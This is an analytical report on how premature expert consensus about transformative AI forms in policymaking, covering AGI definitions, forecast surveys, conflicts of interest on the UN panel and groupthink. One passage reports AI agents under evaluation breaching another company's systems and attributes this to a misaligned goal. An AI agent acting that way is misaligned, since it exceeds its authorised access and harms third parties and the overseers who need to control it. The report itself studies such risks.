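# Premature consensus about transformative AI in policymaking: how it forms, what it costs and how to keep forecasts calibrated

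## What premature consensus means and why it matters for AI policy

Premature consensus is agreement that a group reaches, or that others believe it has reached, before anyone has examined the evidence and the objections. AI policy is vulnerable to it because governments must judge now how powerful AI will become and how soon, while the experts they would normally ask don't agree.

A public example dates from mid-2023. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety issued its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which contained a one-sentence appeal to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Thirteen days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded, telling reporters that scientists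 and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity", comparable to the danger of nuclear war (*Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, 2023).

Those are different claims. The signatories ranked a risk among the world's priorities but gave no probability or date. Guterres turned that ranking into a finding about AI, though the Center had already gone partway there by putting the risk of extinction "on scale with nuclear war" in its press release headline. The signatories also hadn't presented their statement as their field's settled view. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023) quoted a preamble in which they said that such worries were hard to voice and that they hoped to "open up discussion".

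Fisher and Severini (2025), two political scientists at Georgetown University, use the episode in *Making AI Inevitable* to show how a divided field can appear to agree. In their account, Guterres presented the warning as the uniform assessment of experts and passed over two disputes, one about whether very capable AI would be dangerous or beneficial and another, which gets less attention, about whether it would transform society at all. This is a little harsh on Guterres, who attributed the warning to AI's developers and added that it must not distract from the damage digital platforms were already doing. Still, few listeners would have guessed that the experts disagreed.

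The word "premature" describes how a group came to agree, so a premature consensus may still turn out to be correct. A committee may settle too early on the view that AI will soon transform society, or on the view that it will not. In both cases, the members have no good way to tell whether they are right or to notice when the facts change.

### Real, supposed and verbal agreement

Agreement is real when people who are asked separately about the same well-defined claim give about the same answer, though it may still be premature if they all rely on one untested source. Agreement is only assumed when members of a group or outsiders believe the group agrees but nobody has asked, which is roughly what happened with the extinction statement. Sometimes people agree on a word but mean different things by it.

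The meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) often shifts. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, traced its meaning through a conversation between the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's former special adviser on AI. AGI was first defined as a system that could do anything a person could do behind a computer, but better. The definition then narrowed to "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", widened to systems that can do almost any cognitive task, and ended as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, which Salvaggio points out also describes a calculator.

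In a more recent case, President Trump issued an executive order on 29 September 2026 telling US agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In the technology industry, the new term usually means an intellect beyond the best human minds. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order instead gives it the existing statutory meaning of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. The order came before a new legal definition, which the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep the old term, and Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, expects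 Congress to reserve the new one for models near the high bar it implies. An auditor therefore can't infer what an agency expects AI to do from the words "Super Intelligence" in its memo.

### The terms of the debate

Transformative AI means AI of any kind whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial or agricultural revolution. In this report, AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, unless otherwise stated. Other definitions of AGI are also in use. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has proposed one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, points to an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. A company might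 meet the financial definitions years before the scientific one, or the other way round, so nobody can agree or disagree with a forecast of "AGI by 2030" without knowing which definition it uses.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability, and a proper one gives a probability for each date. In an invented example, an adviser gives a 20% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by 2033 and 75% by 2045. "AGI is seven years away" omits most of this information. Two advisers who agree on 50% by 2033 may give very different probabilities for 2028, and a minister with a two-year budget needs the 2028 figure.

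Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated adviser gives each of twenty events a 70% chance, about fourteen will happen. Premature consensus damages calibration because people treat each other's agreement as evidence. A committee that talks itself from 60% to 90% without learning anything new has probably made its estimate worse, even if the event then happens, since a single outcome is weak evidence of good or bad calibration.

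### Capability, diffusion and impact

Policy discussions often merge three claims about AI: what it will be able to do (capability), how fast people and organisations will adopt it (diffusion), and how much society will change (impact). Evidence for one is only partial evidence for the next. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports a UN panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. From this estimate of capability alone, a health minister cannot infer how many hospitals will buy the systems, whether regulators will let doctors rely on them, or whether patients will live longer.

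Merging separate claims about AI into one can inflate a forecast. Suppose a committee gives an 80% chance that AI will match skilled professionals by a certain date, a 50% chance that wide adoption will follow within ten years if it does, and a 40% chance that wide adoption will bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. If the members agree on the 80% and then write that transformative AI is coming, they are treating a 16% chance of getting there by this route as an 80% chance.

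AI could also change society without anyone choosing to adopt it, and the scientists who worry most about loss of control have this in mind. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concerns an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel identified three factors: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Slow adoption by hospitals would not protect against such an incident. A committee that takes the danger seriously should estimate its probability separately and add it to the forecast, allowing for any overlap with change through adoption. The panel avoided a premature conclusion either way, neither predicting a severe loss of control nor treating the uncertainty as a sign that the systems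 would stay controllable.

The distinction also affects whom policymakers should consult. Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute over impact is fundamentally about history and the nature of technological change, and that engineering settles less of it than policymakers assume. They divide the disputants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", who differ on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame a forecast should use, and what path technology follows in the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, grants that each technology levels off but holds that its successor improves faster, so overall progress stays exponential. Knowing how to train a large model helps someone judge whether current methods can keep scaling, which Fisher and Severini accept is a technical matter, but it does not qualify them to judge Kurzweil's claim. Fisher and Severini place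 the heaviest burden of argument on those who call transformation inevitable and a lighter one on those who only give it a probability. Skeptics who put that probability near zero must also defend their estimate.

### Two opposite complaints

In March 2025, Salvaggio complained that policymakers were behaving as if AGI were imminent when most researchers did not think so. The evidence was a survey in which most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The survey question was about one method, however, and a researcher could reject that method and still expect AGI soon by another. The AI Now Institute went further the same year, calling AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a milestone so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim. In its account, the promise of AGI lets governments avoid acting on the AI people already live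 with, since the race to AGI seems to continue on its own. The institute also objects that warnings of extinction have reduced the debate to whether to go faster or slower.

The contrary complaint is that official and expert opinion keeps underrating AI. Fisher and Severini quote Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, who told Congress in 2024 that public and policy conversations often treated AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while engineers at the big companies pursued it seriously. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, warned in July 2026 that capabilities were advancing faster than scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A stronger version of the complaint is that experts' own forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. Settling that claim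 requires a record of their forecasts scored against outcomes.

Both complaints can fairly be made of the same government, for example one that subsidises data centres because it expects AGI but has no plan for what to do when AGI arrives.

In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Holland Michel (2023) reviewed national strategies, bills and technical literature in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House. He found four assumptions repeated so often that readers would take them to be based on evidence: that AI is intelligent, that more data makes better AI, that states are in a race, and that engineers can build ethics into AI. He advised policymakers to notice when a policy rests on an assumption without firm evidence, to ask who benefits from it, and to try out alternatives.

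This is useful as history, and so are Holland Michel's mistakes. He wrote that some governments, including the British, assumed as a matter of policy that machine intelligence would grow until it reached AGI. But the British strategy, as he quotes it, commits the government only to "take seriously the possibility of AGI". He read a possibility as a prediction, much as others did with the extinction statement. He also assumed that AI was inherently limited and had imitated only a few facets of human intelligence in narrow tasks. His remedy was sound, but he needed to apply it to this assumption too, which has held up badly. By the summer of 2026, AI agents were breaking into a real company's systems while being tested.

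### Who advises and who decides

At the end of 2026 these are among the bodies that shape official views of AI:

- The UN's scientific panel, 40 experts from all regions, assesses evidence on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks for every member state; the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* promises a further annual report in time for an intergovernmental dialogue in May 2027.
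- The International AI Safety Report is a periodic review, by a large group of experts under Bengio, of research on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it carries and the safeguards available.
- National AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, test advanced models and tell their governments what they find.
- The White House task force, which the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, is working out how the US government should handle the rapid development of AI.

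The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not independent of each other, because Bengio, who signed the extinction statement, co-chairs the first and chairs the second. Their agreement is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than two separate confirmations would be. The UN panel also faces political pressure. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says such a body must balance governments' desire for science attuned to political realities against scientists' need for freedom from political influence. Experts in that position have a reason to settle for wording that everyone can sign.

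### Why the first agreement counts most

Early agreement does the most harm because it fixes the question, the options and the budget before anyone has tested them.

The questions policymakers ask can leave their assumptions untested. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force used its first official meeting, on 15 October, to commission a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The task force named three reasonable areas to study: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and model control and accountability. The list omits employment and the speed of AI progress and adoption, so the study is unlikely to correct mistaken assumptions about them. Similarly, *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's agreed definition of AI obscures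 the role of the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio predicts that policies based on the definition will do the same, though it is too soon to check.

How policymakers frame AI risk shapes which policies they consider. The Oman Observer's *AI threat similar to nuclear war risk* (2023) reported that when Guterres likened AI to nuclear war, he also disclosed that the UN was considering a watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Someone who had compared AI to aviation might have thought first of incident reporting.

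Deadlines and spending then make the choice hard to undo. The task force has 120 days, which end in mid-February 2027 if counted from that first meeting. By early December, six companies had already agreed with it to hire external auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Those may well be good measures at any level of AI progress, but they will have staff and contracts before the task force's time is up. Agreement that AI will amount to little also affects spending, though less visibly, because a government that regards AGI as marketing will not pay for the tests that might change its mind.

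A serious objection is that waiting can be the worse mistake. The UN panel describes a dilemma in which policymakers need evidence, but clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. This is a good reason to act early but not to agree early, since a government can hire inspectors, fund tests or set a temporary rule while its advisers still disagree, provided that it records the disagreement and does not treat the decision as proof that the argument is over.

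## Checking whether experts agree

A government that wants to record its advisers' disagreement must first find out how much they disagree. The claim that "experts agree" can mislead in three ways: the experts use one word for different things, an average hides a wide spread of opinion, or the experts agree because they have all relied on the same evidence. The government should check definitions first, because it can't measure the spread of opinion until the experts have all answered the same question.

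### Whether the experts mean the same thing

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe a trap they call the "illusion of consensus", in which people who share a term seem to agree on goals that are in fact disputed. They argue that the illusion grows from familiarity, as journalists, companies and researchers repeat "AGI" until readers feel they know what it means and assume that everyone else understands it the same way. Because the matter looks settled, nobody asks what the goal is or should be.

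Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to people who repeat claims about AGI as if the dispute over the term were settled. They exempt advocates of AGI who openly call for study of where definitions and predictions diverge. They don't mind the dispute itself. Scholars also dispute the meaning of privacy, which may be healthy because it lets the concept adapt as technology and society change.

Their paper is about research goals, but forecasts have the same problem. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on the company's GPT-6 Astra model by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". A month later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AGI was two to three years away. They probably mean different things by AGI, since otherwise one of them is wrong about whether it already exists. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray,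 fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which is a fair description of Brockman's usage but less so of Hassabis's.

The remedy is to replace the word "AGI" with a specific test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. An auditor can send every expert this definition and ask for a probability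 and a date. If experts object to the definition, their objections will show where they differ.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Experts who accept the same definition may still start from different views of history. Fisher and Severini divide each of their two camps into a strong and a weak version:

- **Strong transformationalists** think AI will inevitably remake society. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge said so in 1983, while admitting that nobody could yet predict how. Vinge later pointed to accelerating technology, machines that improve themselves and competitors who dare not hold back.
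- **Weak transformationalists** think the same outcome likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it depend on two conditions, that current trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible.
- **Weak skeptics** are willing to forecast technology over the long run but think the transformationalists have chosen the wrong curve.
- **Strong skeptics** doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, would estimate AI's economic effect for only ten years.

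A committee can easily misread a strong skeptic who declines to forecast 2050. A chair who counts that person as predicting that little will have changed by then is recording a forecast the skeptic never made.

Of the three questions that divide the camps, whether intelligence can exist outside biology matters least to a committee. The philosopher John Searle argued that it could not. A committee can set this question aside for most policy purposes, because a system that passed the Forecasting Research Institute's test would disrupt office work whether or not it understood anything.

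Experts can also seem to disagree because they are forecasting different periods. An economist who expects small effects within ten years and an inventor who expects a transformation in the 2040s may not disagree. A committee can usually clear this up by asking both about the same years.

The hardest question is what path technology follows. Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data behind Kurzweil's case for exponential progress, argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets limits and levels off in an S-shaped curve. Skeptics can also cite a 2020 economics study that found research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. But the S-curve needs as much evidence as the exponential. In 2005 Modis fitted one to internet adoption and expected use to stabilise at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Fisher and Severini go too far when they say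 that answers to all three questions, including this one, lie beyond scientific proof, because forecasts from such curves can be checked against later data, and Modis's was wrong by twenty points.

### How wide the spread is

The best current picture of expert opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The organisers chose 339 experts from industry, academia and policy and ask them for precise forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also puts questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Because the organisers picked the experts, the results describe this panel and not the whole field.

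In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies from minor ones up to level 10. The average probabilities were:

| Level of impact by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards, at level 7 | 30% | 34.5% |
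| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Of the experts who answered this question in both the first and eighth waves, 53% rated level 8, an effect about as large as electricity's, the single most likely outcome. An official could truthfully report this as experts expecting AI to matter about as much as electricity, but the report would omit how much probability they give to other outcomes. The average expert gives level 8 a 35% chance and levels 9 and 10 together another 35%. The average forecast for transformative AI by 2040 is therefore 70% if an effect as large as electricity's counts as transformative, and 35% if the effect must be as large as agriculture's.

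Over the nine months between the two waves, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. Most participants stayed within one level of their first answer, but 15% moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level, so the small rise in the average understates how much individuals changed their minds.

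The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists will agree that AGI exists by the Forecasting Research Institute's test. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The institute's heading for this result gives the 2050 date without the condition. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the even-odds date to the later 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two questions may come from different experts. The forecasts are also about what panellists will say, and an earlier question of this kind led to an error that the institute corrected, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

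Oddly, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would have an effect at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some may expect AI to transform society without ever passing the test for AGI. Part of the gap may also be statistical, because the impact figure is a mean, which a few high forecasts can pull up, while the AGI figure comes from medians.

The quartiles of 2039 and 2065 describe how unsure a typical expert is. A committee also needs to know how much forecasters disagree. Some prominent ones give much earlier dates, including Hassabis, Anthropic's head Amodei (2026) in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. In November, group members Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

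| Forecaster | What must exist | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert, from the Forecasting Research Institute | AGI by the institute's test | Most panellists agree before 2100 that it exists | 50% by 2050 |
| LEAP's median superforecaster, same source | The same | The same | 50% by 2047 |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "Powerful AI", likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre | Scaling laws hold for another year or two | Likely |
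| Hassabis, October 2026, reported by Kanchwala | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | None reported | Two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers so good that a company would rather rely on them alone | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |

Differing definitions cannot explain a gap this large. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That standard is at least as demanding as the LEAP test, yet LEAP's experts give AGI a lower chance of arriving by 2039. Some of the difference comes from when the forecasts were made. Less than three months before Lifland and colleagues gave theirs, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave only a 50% chance that superhuman AI researchers would arrive before 2029, and LEAP's experts may also have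 changed their forecasts since May.

The laboratory leaders' forecasts are harder to use because they carry no probabilities. Nobody can tell whether Hassabis's "two to three years" is his best guess or close to certain. The forecasts still should not be dismissed, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups had predicted slower progress than occurred. Officials would currently be wrong to say that experts agree either that AGI is imminent or that it is decades away.

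### What economists disagree about

Two economists may give different growth figures because they disagree about AI's capabilities or about its impact, and a committee can't tell which from the figures alone. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) designed a survey to separate the two disagreements and reported it in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. They questioned academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

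Each respondent gave a probability for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days, and in the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The respondents then forecast the economy under each scenario.

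Conditional forecasts can separate disagreements about AI capabilities from disagreements about their economic effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every economist expects 2% growth without rapid AI progress. Two economists both expect 4% growth with rapid progress, but one gives it a 20% chance and the other 40%. Their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 2.8%, and the 0.4-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about capabilities. Two others both give rapid progress a 30% chance, but one expects 3% growth if it happens and the other expects 8%. Their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 3.8%, and the 1.5-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about effects.

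Karger and colleagues similarly broke down experts' actual disagreement about long-run economic outcomes. They found that it came mainly from different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less from different beliefs about the pace of progress. So a committee that spends its hearings on how fast models are improving will not address most of the economic disagreement.

Some of the apparent disagreement about AI's effects may be disagreement about its capabilities. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, but the long-run forecasts extend to 2050. Economists who accept the same 2030 scenario could still forecast different effects for 2050 because they disagree about how much AI will advance in the twenty years between.

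The survey also found that economists' close agreement on overall growth hid a dispute about the effects of rapid AI progress. The median respondent in every group forecast annual growth of 2.5%, a little above the usual official and private medium-term forecasts of about 2%, and economists' overall forecasts clustered tightly. Yet the average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. When asked what would follow from rapid progress, economists forecast 3.5% growth and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050, and their answers varied much more. A finance minister who saw only the overall growth forecasts would conclude that economists agreed about AI, when what they mostly agreed on was that its largest effects were unlikely.

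Opinions also varied more within the groups than between them, so inviting one economist and one AI engineer doesn't guarantee two different views. A chair who wants both sides represented should ask candidates for their forecasts before choosing them.

### How many independent opinions there are

Forty experts who agree are much better evidence than four only if they could have been wrong separately. Statisticians have a formula for the effective number of independent opinions:

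n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of experts and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. ρ is 0 if one expert's mistake gives no clue to another's and 1 if they all make the same mistake. To derive the formula, suppose each estimate has variance σ². The average of n correlated estimates then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, and the average of m independent ones has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives n_eff.

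For a panel of 40, the size of the UN's scientific panel, and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7. Forty divided by 12.7 is about 3.1, so the panel's average is about as reliable as that of three independent experts. Doubling the membership to 80 raises the figure only to 3.2, and it can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3, however many members are added. Recruiting people who think differently helps far more, because reducing the correlation to 0.1 would make a panel of 40 as reliable as about eight independent experts.

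The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure the correlation between experts' errors about transformative AI until the outcomes are known. The formula also assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that every pair's errors are equally correlated. Agreement alone doesn't show that experts share errors, since astronomers agree about the next eclipse because the evidence is good. A panel of 40 may also find facts and objections that three people would miss, even if its average forecast is no better than theirs.

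An auditor can't calculate ρ but can look for what raises it. Shared evidence is the easiest cause to find. Lifland and colleagues say that the biggest single influence on their new forecasts was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If that estimate is too high, every forecast in the group is likely to be too early. A minister who consults both METR and the AI Futures Project therefore hears at least some of the same evidence twice.

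A survey may also reach people who already share a view. Bostrom cited surveys of experts to support the claim that human-level AI was likely by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31% of the people approached for the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. People who think AGI is a serious subject are also more likely to answer questions about it.

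Agreement among people who expect less of AI deserves the same suspicion. Karger and colleagues report that economists defended forecasts close to past trends by citing, among other things, historical growth rates and the slow adoption of earlier technologies. If AI breaks with that history, many of them will be wrong for the same reason. Salvaggio, who complained that policymakers were treating AGI as imminent, also co-wrote Blili-Hamelin's paper, so their objections to the term "AGI" are not independent. Five people, including the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, worked on both of the main surveys, LEAP and the Chicago Fed paper.

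Shared training can also lead experts to hold similar opinions. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that warnings of catastrophe were overstated and that someone could always switch off a misbehaving system, while those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to reject both ideas. Academics agreed more than safety researchers that AGI was too far away to worry about, averaging 3.18 and 1.86 respectively on a five-point scale.

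Most of those safety researchers had come through a single fellowship in Cambridge, and Field was affiliated with it too. There were only about ten of them, and 10% of the people Field wrote to replied, so the survey is poor evidence of what safety researchers generally believe. It does illustrate how a committee could recruit ten advisers from one network and mistake their shared training for independent agreement.

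It also helps to ask who employs and funds each expert, because advisers with the same employer or funder may have the same reasons to lean one way. For example, a grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the research in the Chicago Fed paper, according to the paper's first page. Such an interest does not make a forecast wrong, and people inside AI companies often have the best information. An auditor can roughly gauge how independent the experts are by asking each one which piece of evidence moved their forecast most, where they trained and who pays them, and then counting the different answers.

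### Conflicts of interest on the UN panel

When the UN named the members of its scientific panel on AI, Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) reported that they included employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, listed the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the report did not include the amounts or conditions of the funding, or declarations of members' interests, but they added that this was not evidence of capture.

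They also criticised the panel's evidence. The panel warns that AI developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about capabilities rely heavily on figures from developers and people close to them. One example is its estimate of how fast AI's tasks are growing in complexity. Another comes from flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, which traces the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model to two Anthropic web pages and a post by a participant in an Anthropic project. The blog post is polemical, but anyone can check its references.

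The dispute sharpened on 25 September, when the British outlet Byline Times alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose systems it assesses. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest, according to *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). This is a significant concession because the panel's title includes the word "independent". However, a conflict of interest is a situation that could bias someone's judgement, so acknowledging one is not the same as admitting that money changed a finding. To show that it did, a critic would have to point to a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

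The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments did not specify in the panel's founding document how it would settle its rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual members' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer public declarations. They also favor a conflicts committee that can require members to stand aside, and pooled funding that no single donor can tie to a particular report.

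They also disclose that one of them, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, add that the site has received money from the Omidyar Network.

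## How a committee agrees too early, and how it shows

Advisers who trained in different places and have no stake in the answer can still lose their independence once they start meeting. They may value harmony above criticism, follow whoever spoke first, discuss only what they all already know, strengthen one another's existing views, or keep quiet to protect their careers. An auditor needs to tell these causes apart because a remedy for one may not fix another.

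### Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, whose forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had approved the plan after discussing it with some of the ablest people in his government. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain how they went so wrong, and also why officers left Pearl Harbor unprepared and officials escalated the wars in Korea and Vietnam. His answer was groupthink, in which the members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. In his account, they adopt the group's norms as their own and go easy on its ideas even in their private thoughts, rather than keeping quiet for fear of punishment.

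*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) lists the seven conditions that Janis eventually named as making groupthink likely. The first is cohesion. Four more are faults of organisation: the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader is not impartial, it has no methodical procedure for reaching decisions, and its members are too alike. The last two come from the situation: stress from an outside threat and a temporary loss of self-esteem, for example after a recent failure.

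He also described eight symptoms, most of which he illustrated from the Bay of Pigs:

| Symptom | What happened before the invasion |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The group assumed that the US role would stay secret, and went on assuming it after news of the plan leaked |
| Rationalising warnings away | Janis's example is Vietnam, where officials predicted that six weeks of bombing would bring peace talks and, when someone asked what would happen if it didn't, said that four more weeks would |
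| Belief in the group's own morality | Senator William Fulbright put his misgivings to the group in a speech, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of opponents | Advisers accepted that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army was weak and that he could not put down uprisings |
| Pressure on doubters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once instead of asking who shared it |
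| Self-censorship | Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected in a memorandum but raised only "a few timid questions" in meetings |
| Illusion of unanimity | Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defence held widely different assumptions about the plan |
| Mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information | Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on the objections of three officials outside the group |

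Janis expected these symptoms to produce seven faults in the decision. The group considers too few options and too few objectives, does not examine the risks of its preferred option, never reconsiders the options it rejected, gathers little information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan in case that choice fails. Kennedy's advisers, for example, gathered little information about Castro. None of them questioned the CIA's planners about his air force, his army or his political skill, and the planners were wrong about all three.

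At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one to vote for or against the plan but did not call on Schlesinger, the one person there whom he knew to have serious misgivings. A list of the votes would not have shown Schlesinger's objections, although Kennedy already had them in writing. An auditor who suspects groupthink should therefore look for objections that people wrote down or raised privately with a colleague but that never reached the record of the meeting.

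### Which parts of the theory survive

The Bay of Pigs illustrates the theory but cannot test it, because Janis built the theory partly from that case and knew how it had ended. Later case studies have a similar weakness. Nearly all of those that Rose reviews found signs of groupthink, but most of the researchers chose a known failure and then looked for the symptoms, and a determined search would probably find a few in any committee. One researcher found them even in decisions about the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, which had a good outcome.

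A fairer test compares many decisions, good and bad, to see whether the badly made ones turned out worse. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, did this for 19 crises that US presidents faced after the Second World War. They scored each crisis for the seven decision faults, and outside experts rated its outcome for US interests and for international conflict. The more faults a decision had, the worse both outcomes tended to be.

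Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected that the study relied on incomplete sources. Welch re-examined the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the best documented of the 19 cases, and argued that new evidence cast doubt on the study's conclusions and its standard for good procedure. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989), in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, replied in the same issue of the journal. Rescoring one case in 19 would probably not remove the pattern. But if the sources were misleading about the crisis historians know best, they may be worse for the others. Historians may also look harder for mistakes when they know a decision ended badly, which could create a false link between faults and outcomes.

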